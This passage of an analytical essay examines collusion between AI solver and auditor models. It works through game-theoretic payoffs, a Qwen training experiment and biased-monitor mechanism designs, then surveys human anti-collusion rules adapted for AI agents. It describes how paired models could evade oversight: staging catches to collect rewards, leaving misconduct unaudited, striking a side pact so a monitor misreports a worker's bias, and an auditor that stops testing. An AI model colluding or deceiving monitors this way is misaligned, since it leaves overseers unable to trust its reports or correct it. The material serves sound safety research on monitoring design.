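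The solver receives *r_A* if the examination finds nothing wrong or never takes place, and *r_M* if it reveals misconduct. Misconduct also gives the solver a private benefit, *Ω*, which might come from earlier training that rewarded convincing answers. The auditor pays *r_audit* for every audit, receives *r_catch* if it exposes misconduct and loses *r_fp* if the answer was good. Suppose *r_A* = 1, *r_M* = −1, *Ω* = 0.5, *r_catch* = 1, *r_fp* = 1 and *r_audit* = 0.2. The payoffs, with the solver's first, are:

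| | Auditor audits | Auditor does not audit |
|---|---|---|
| Solver behaves | 1, −1.2 | 1, 0 |
| Solver misbehaves | −0.5, 0.8 | 1.5, 0 |

If the solver always behaves, auditing only costs the auditor, so it stops. The solver then gains by misbehaving, which makes auditing worthwhile again, and that in turn makes the solver behave. The only equilibrium is for both to randomise, with these probabilities:

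chance that the solver behaves = (*r_catch* − *r_audit*) / (*r_catch* + *r_fp*) = 0.4

chance that the auditor audits = *Ω* / (*r_A* − *r_M*) = 0.25

The solver therefore misbehaves without an audit 45 per cent of the time.

Punishing the solver more heavily increases unaudited misconduct. If *r_M* falls from −1 to −3, the auditor needs to audit only half as often to keep the solver indifferent. The solver still behaves 40 per cent of the time, so misconduct without an audit rises to 52.5 per cent. To make the solver behave more often, the principal must change the auditor's rewards. For instance, raising *r_catch* to 3 increases good behaviour to 70 per cent.

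Agarwal and colleagues analyse each model's incentives separately, but adding the two payoffs in each cell shows what the pair would choose if they acted together. Their combined payoff is 1 for good behaviour without an audit, 1 on average at the equilibrium, and 1.5 for misconduct without an audit, so they would prefer unaudited misconduct. Changing the five rewards cannot alter this preference, because the principal gives the reward *r_A* for any unaudited answer. The pair therefore always gains *Ω* from misconduct that the auditor leaves unaudited.

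The auditor earns nothing on average in equilibrium, so any enforceable side payment is enough to make it collude. Without enforcement, it could gain 0.8 by exposing a solver that trusted it. But if the auditor shares the solver's aim and would therefore lose more than 0.8 by exposing it, the auditor needs neither payment nor enforcement to collude.

A larger reward for catching misconduct, *r_catch*, gives the pair another way to gain. The solver can misbehave deliberately so that the auditor catches it, which is worth *r_catch* − 0.7 to them in total. Staged catches are worth more to the pair than good behaviour if *r_catch* is above 1.7, and more than misconduct without an audit if it is above 2.2. The reward of 3 that improved the behaviour of separate models would therefore lead a colluding pair to stage every catch. The principal can avoid this by lowering the auditor's penalty for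 false alarms, *r_fp*, instead of raising the reward. With *r_catch* at 1 and *r_fp* at zero, separate models behave well 80 per cent of the time, and staged catches are worth less to a colluding pair than good behaviour.

To deter the pair from misconduct that the auditor lets pass, the principal needs information from outside it. Suppose people examine 5 per cent of the answers that the auditor lets through, and the pair loses *P* if they find misconduct. The pair prefers to behave if

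1.5 − 0.05*P* < 1,

so *P* must be above 10, five times the difference between *r_A* and *r_M*. If people can check only 1 per cent of the answers, *P* must be above 50.

Agarwal and colleagues propose that a judge, such as a person or a debate between models, examine every answer the auditor flags and a random share of the others. The random draw happens after both models have acted, so they can't adapt to it. Missing a bad answer can lead to a penalty for the auditor as well as the solver, so the auditor can't protect itself by staying silent.

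The judge's mistakes raise the joint penalty needed for deterrence. If the judge recognises 70 per cent of bad answers but also wrongly flags 20 per cent of good ones, the penalty must be above 20. A pair that always behaved would still lose about 0.2 per answer on average.

### Training the two models together

Agarwal and colleagues also trained a solver and an auditor from the same Qwen coding model with 7 billion parameters. The solver either wrote a program or declined the task. The auditor then either wrote a test intended to expose a bug or declined. In each of 80 rounds, the researchers trained the solver while holding the auditor fixed, then the reverse. Because neither model was likely to settle at the game's equilibrium, a separate program chose one of eight sets of rewards for each round, based on how well earlier choices had worked.

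The table shows how often the solver submitted a wrong program, as a share of all attempts and refusals:

| Training | Wrong programs |
|---|---|
| Before training | 61.9% |
| Rewards chosen anew each round | 28.6% |
| Fixed rewards for right and wrong answers | 60.8% |
| Fixed default rewards | 59.8% |
| Solver trained alone | 62.2% |

On LiveCodeBench, a different set of 400 programming problems, the solver with changing rewards submitted wrong programs 56.75 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent under fixed rewards for right and wrong answers. Much of the improvement came from declining more problems, and it solved fewer overall. But it mostly declined problems it couldn't solve. When the researchers forced it to answer, it failed 99 per cent of the problems it would have declined, compared with 85 per cent of all 400. They ran each kind of training only once.

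A monitor can stop working without colluding. Under the default rewards, the auditor received a small reward for staying silent about correct programs and no penalty for staying silent about faulty ones. Partway through training, it was declining to test 99.7 per cent of the time.

The researchers ran every program against known tests and used the results to set the rewards. Under the default rewards, a wrong program that got past the auditor earned the solver only 0.1, compared with 1 for a correct one. The experiment therefore doesn't test whether the rewards can resist collusion. Collusion is most dangerous when nobody can check the work this easily.

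In another run, the researchers paired a 3-billion-parameter auditor with the 7-billion-parameter solver, and training still gave positive results on their overall measure. This suggests that a monitor can be useful even if it is weaker than the model it checks.

### A monitor with a bias of its own

Bergemann and colleagues ask how much power to give a weak monitor that has its own preferences. Suppose a grower uses a worker model to set the temperature of a greenhouse. The ideal temperature on any day is equally likely to be anywhere from 20 to 21 degrees, and only the worker can tell what it is. The grower's loss is the square of the error. The worker may be unbiased, or it may want the greenhouse 0.3 degrees warmer than the ideal. The monitor wants it 0.1 degrees warmer than the ideal and can tell how biased the worker is, perhaps by reading the worker's reasoning.

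The grower can give the monitor one of three powers. It can let the monitor approve the worker's choice or impose a fixed 20.5 degrees, set limits on the temperature, or design the worker's rewards. The formulas in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* give these average losses for the grower:

| | Approve or reject | Set limits | Design rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker is unbiased | 0 | 0.003 | 0.010 |
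| Worker wants 0.3 degrees too much | 0.090 | 0.063 | 0.010 |

A monitor that can design rewards makes the worker do exactly what the monitor wants. This helps the grower if the worker is biased but makes an unbiased worker's choices worse. If the chance of a biased worker is below about 9 per cent, the grower should let the monitor only approve or reject. If the chance is between 9 and 12 per cent, the grower should let the monitor set limits, and if it is higher, design rewards.

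A monitor that can reject the worker's choice won't always do so when the grower would. The grower would lose 0.083 on average with the fixed 20.5 degrees, less than the 0.090 it loses with a biased worker. The monitor approves anyway, because the worker's choice is only 0.2 degrees warmer than the monitor would like. If the monitor also wanted a temperature 0.3 degrees too high, it would not interfere with a biased worker, whichever power it had.

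Bergemann and colleagues then show how the grower can get the ideal temperature without knowing the monitor's bias, provided the grower knows an upper limit on that bias. The grower prepares a list of reward schedules, one for each bias the worker might have. The monitor reports the worker's bias, and the grower applies the matching schedule to cancel it. Each schedule also rewards two extreme settings, such as 19.2 and 21.8 degrees, just enough that the worker chooses one of them only if the monitor has misreported.

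Suppose the worker's bias is 0.3, and the monitor considers reporting 0.2 to keep the greenhouse 0.1 degrees too warm. On days when the ideal is above 20.9, the worker would then jump to 21.8. The monitor's average loss would rise from 0.010 to 0.056, so it reports the truth.

This proof assumes that the monitor and the worker have no side agreement, so that if the monitor misreports, the worker then does whatever suits it best. But the worker could promise to stop at 21 degrees instead of jumping to 21.8. The monitor could then report 0.2 safely, and its loss would fall to almost nothing. The worker would also gain about 0.11 a day, because the schedule for a smaller bias penalises warmth less.

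The worker could gain up to 0.16 by breaking its promise and jumping to 21.8 on the days with the highest ideal temperatures. If a breach would end the arrangement, the worker will keep its promise as long as it gives each day at least 60 per cent as much weight as the day before. The grower would lose about 0.009 a day under the pact, nearly as much as if the monitor designed the rewards freely.

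### Do incentives work on AI models?

All of these calculations assume that rewards affect what models do. Bergemann and colleagues give three reasons to treat AI systems as responsive to incentives. First, reinforcement learning makes rewarded actions more likely, so a model's preferences are literally whatever training has reinforced. Second, "preferences" can be shorthand for consistent choices, whatever happens inside the model. They cite studies finding that GPT's choices often passed standard tests of consistency, and that larger models chose more consistently than smaller ones. Third, systems competing in markets should come to have coherent preferences, since others could otherwise exploit them through a series of trades that each look attractive but together lose money.

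Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, doubts that incentives designed for people will work on AI agents. Profit sharing and fines rely on self-interest, which AI agents arguably lack. He quotes the legal scholars Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey, who wrote that "robots don't necessarily care about money" and will maximise whatever their programmers tell them to. Developers might be able to build in self-interest, but that could create the conflict between agent and principal that incentives are supposed to resolve.

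Kolt adds that AI agents often fail because they lack competence, not motivation. For example, a customer service agent may give wrong information because the situation is unfamiliar. He considers AI monitors promising but warns that they are open to the same risks as the agents they watch, and that a monitor's failure could do more damage if people had come to rely on it.

Rauba and colleagues reply to a related objection, that people often don't behave as rationally as economists assume. They argue that the assumption fits AI agents better than people, because developers train the agents to optimise an objective.

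Kolt's objection about money is strongest against rewards that are only promised in a model's instructions, and weaker against rewards used in training. Agarwal and colleagues call a model "incentivized" towards a behaviour only if training makes that behaviour more likely, a definition that doesn't require the model to be self-interested. Their default rewards clearly changed the auditor, although for the worse.

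A reward that makes reports more common in training doesn't necessarily prevent collusion. A reward of 22 points outweighs an aim worth 20 only if the model weighs the two against each other, including in situations that never came up in training. Consistent choices are limited evidence that it does, because a model's measured preferences can depend on its instructions, as Bergemann and colleagues acknowledge. A reward that is large enough under one set of instructions may be too small under another.

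Kolt's point about competence matters especially when the monitor shares the worker's faults, because no reward can make it report a fault it can't detect. The company may struggle to tell whether such a monitor is unable or unwilling to report. Under Bergemann and colleagues' assumption that models can hide abilities but not fake them, a failure to report could have either cause.

### Adapting rules made for people

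*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) examines how the rules that governments and companies use against collusion might apply to AI agents. It covers penalties, rewards for informers, audits, market design and the organisation of oversight.

Penalties could include lower rewards, the loss of tools or communication channels, and exclusion from a system. Idowu and colleagues describe a study by Chica and colleagues in which pricing programs that learned by trial and error colluded much less as the penalty for charging high prices rose. Penalties on particular agents are harder to enforce. An Australian court banned the former chief executives of two waste companies from managing corporations for five years, and a ban like this can be enforced because a person's identity doesn't change. But a developer whose model has lost its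 access can bring it back with slightly altered parameters and a new name. It may also be impossible to tell which part of a system, or which stage of its training, led to the collusion.

Leniency programmes spare the first cartel member to confess. The truck maker MAN avoided a fine of about 1.2 billion euros by revealing a cartel to the European Commission. Idowu and colleagues suggest giving immunity to the first AI agent that reports collusion and provides its records, with smaller benefits for later reports. They also describe Banerjee's proposal for pricing programs, in which the first program to cut its price would receive a guaranteed income, but only if the others cut theirs to punish it. The guarantee should give every program an incentive to cut its price first, so in theory nobody ever has to pay for it.

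Rewards for informers have the same weakness as a large *r_catch*. Agents might take turns colluding and reporting each other to collect the reward, or file false reports that take a lot of work to check. Idowu and colleagues add that agents might collude without any internal representation of what they are doing. Rewards would not help if a monitor missed the worker's errors because it had the same blind spot, since it would have no knowledge of collusion to report.

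Some of their other proposals rely on a developer's control over its models. They suggest random audits, giving agents different information, using models with different training, and regularly replacing both agents and monitors. If the agent and monitor are copies of the same model, replacing the monitor with another copy would interrupt their relationship but leave any shared aim in place. They also recommend that the team training agents to perform well should not decide what counts as collusion or when to impose a penalty.

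These rules need someone who wants to enforce them. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that collusion between agents from different companies can also profit the companies that deploy them. It therefore proposes a shared agreement requiring each company to adopt controls and provide monitoring data, so that somebody can look for patterns across all the agents. In its example, sales agents on a marketplace learn independently that price cuts are unprofitable. They exchange no messages that could be intercepted, but their recorded reasoning shows why they keep prices high.

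A company that loses money from faulty software has good reason to want a strict monitor. If it needs the monitor's approval mainly to satisfy a regulator, it may prefer a lenient one, as many factories in Gujarat did. Someone other than the company would then have to choose the monitor and re-check its reports.
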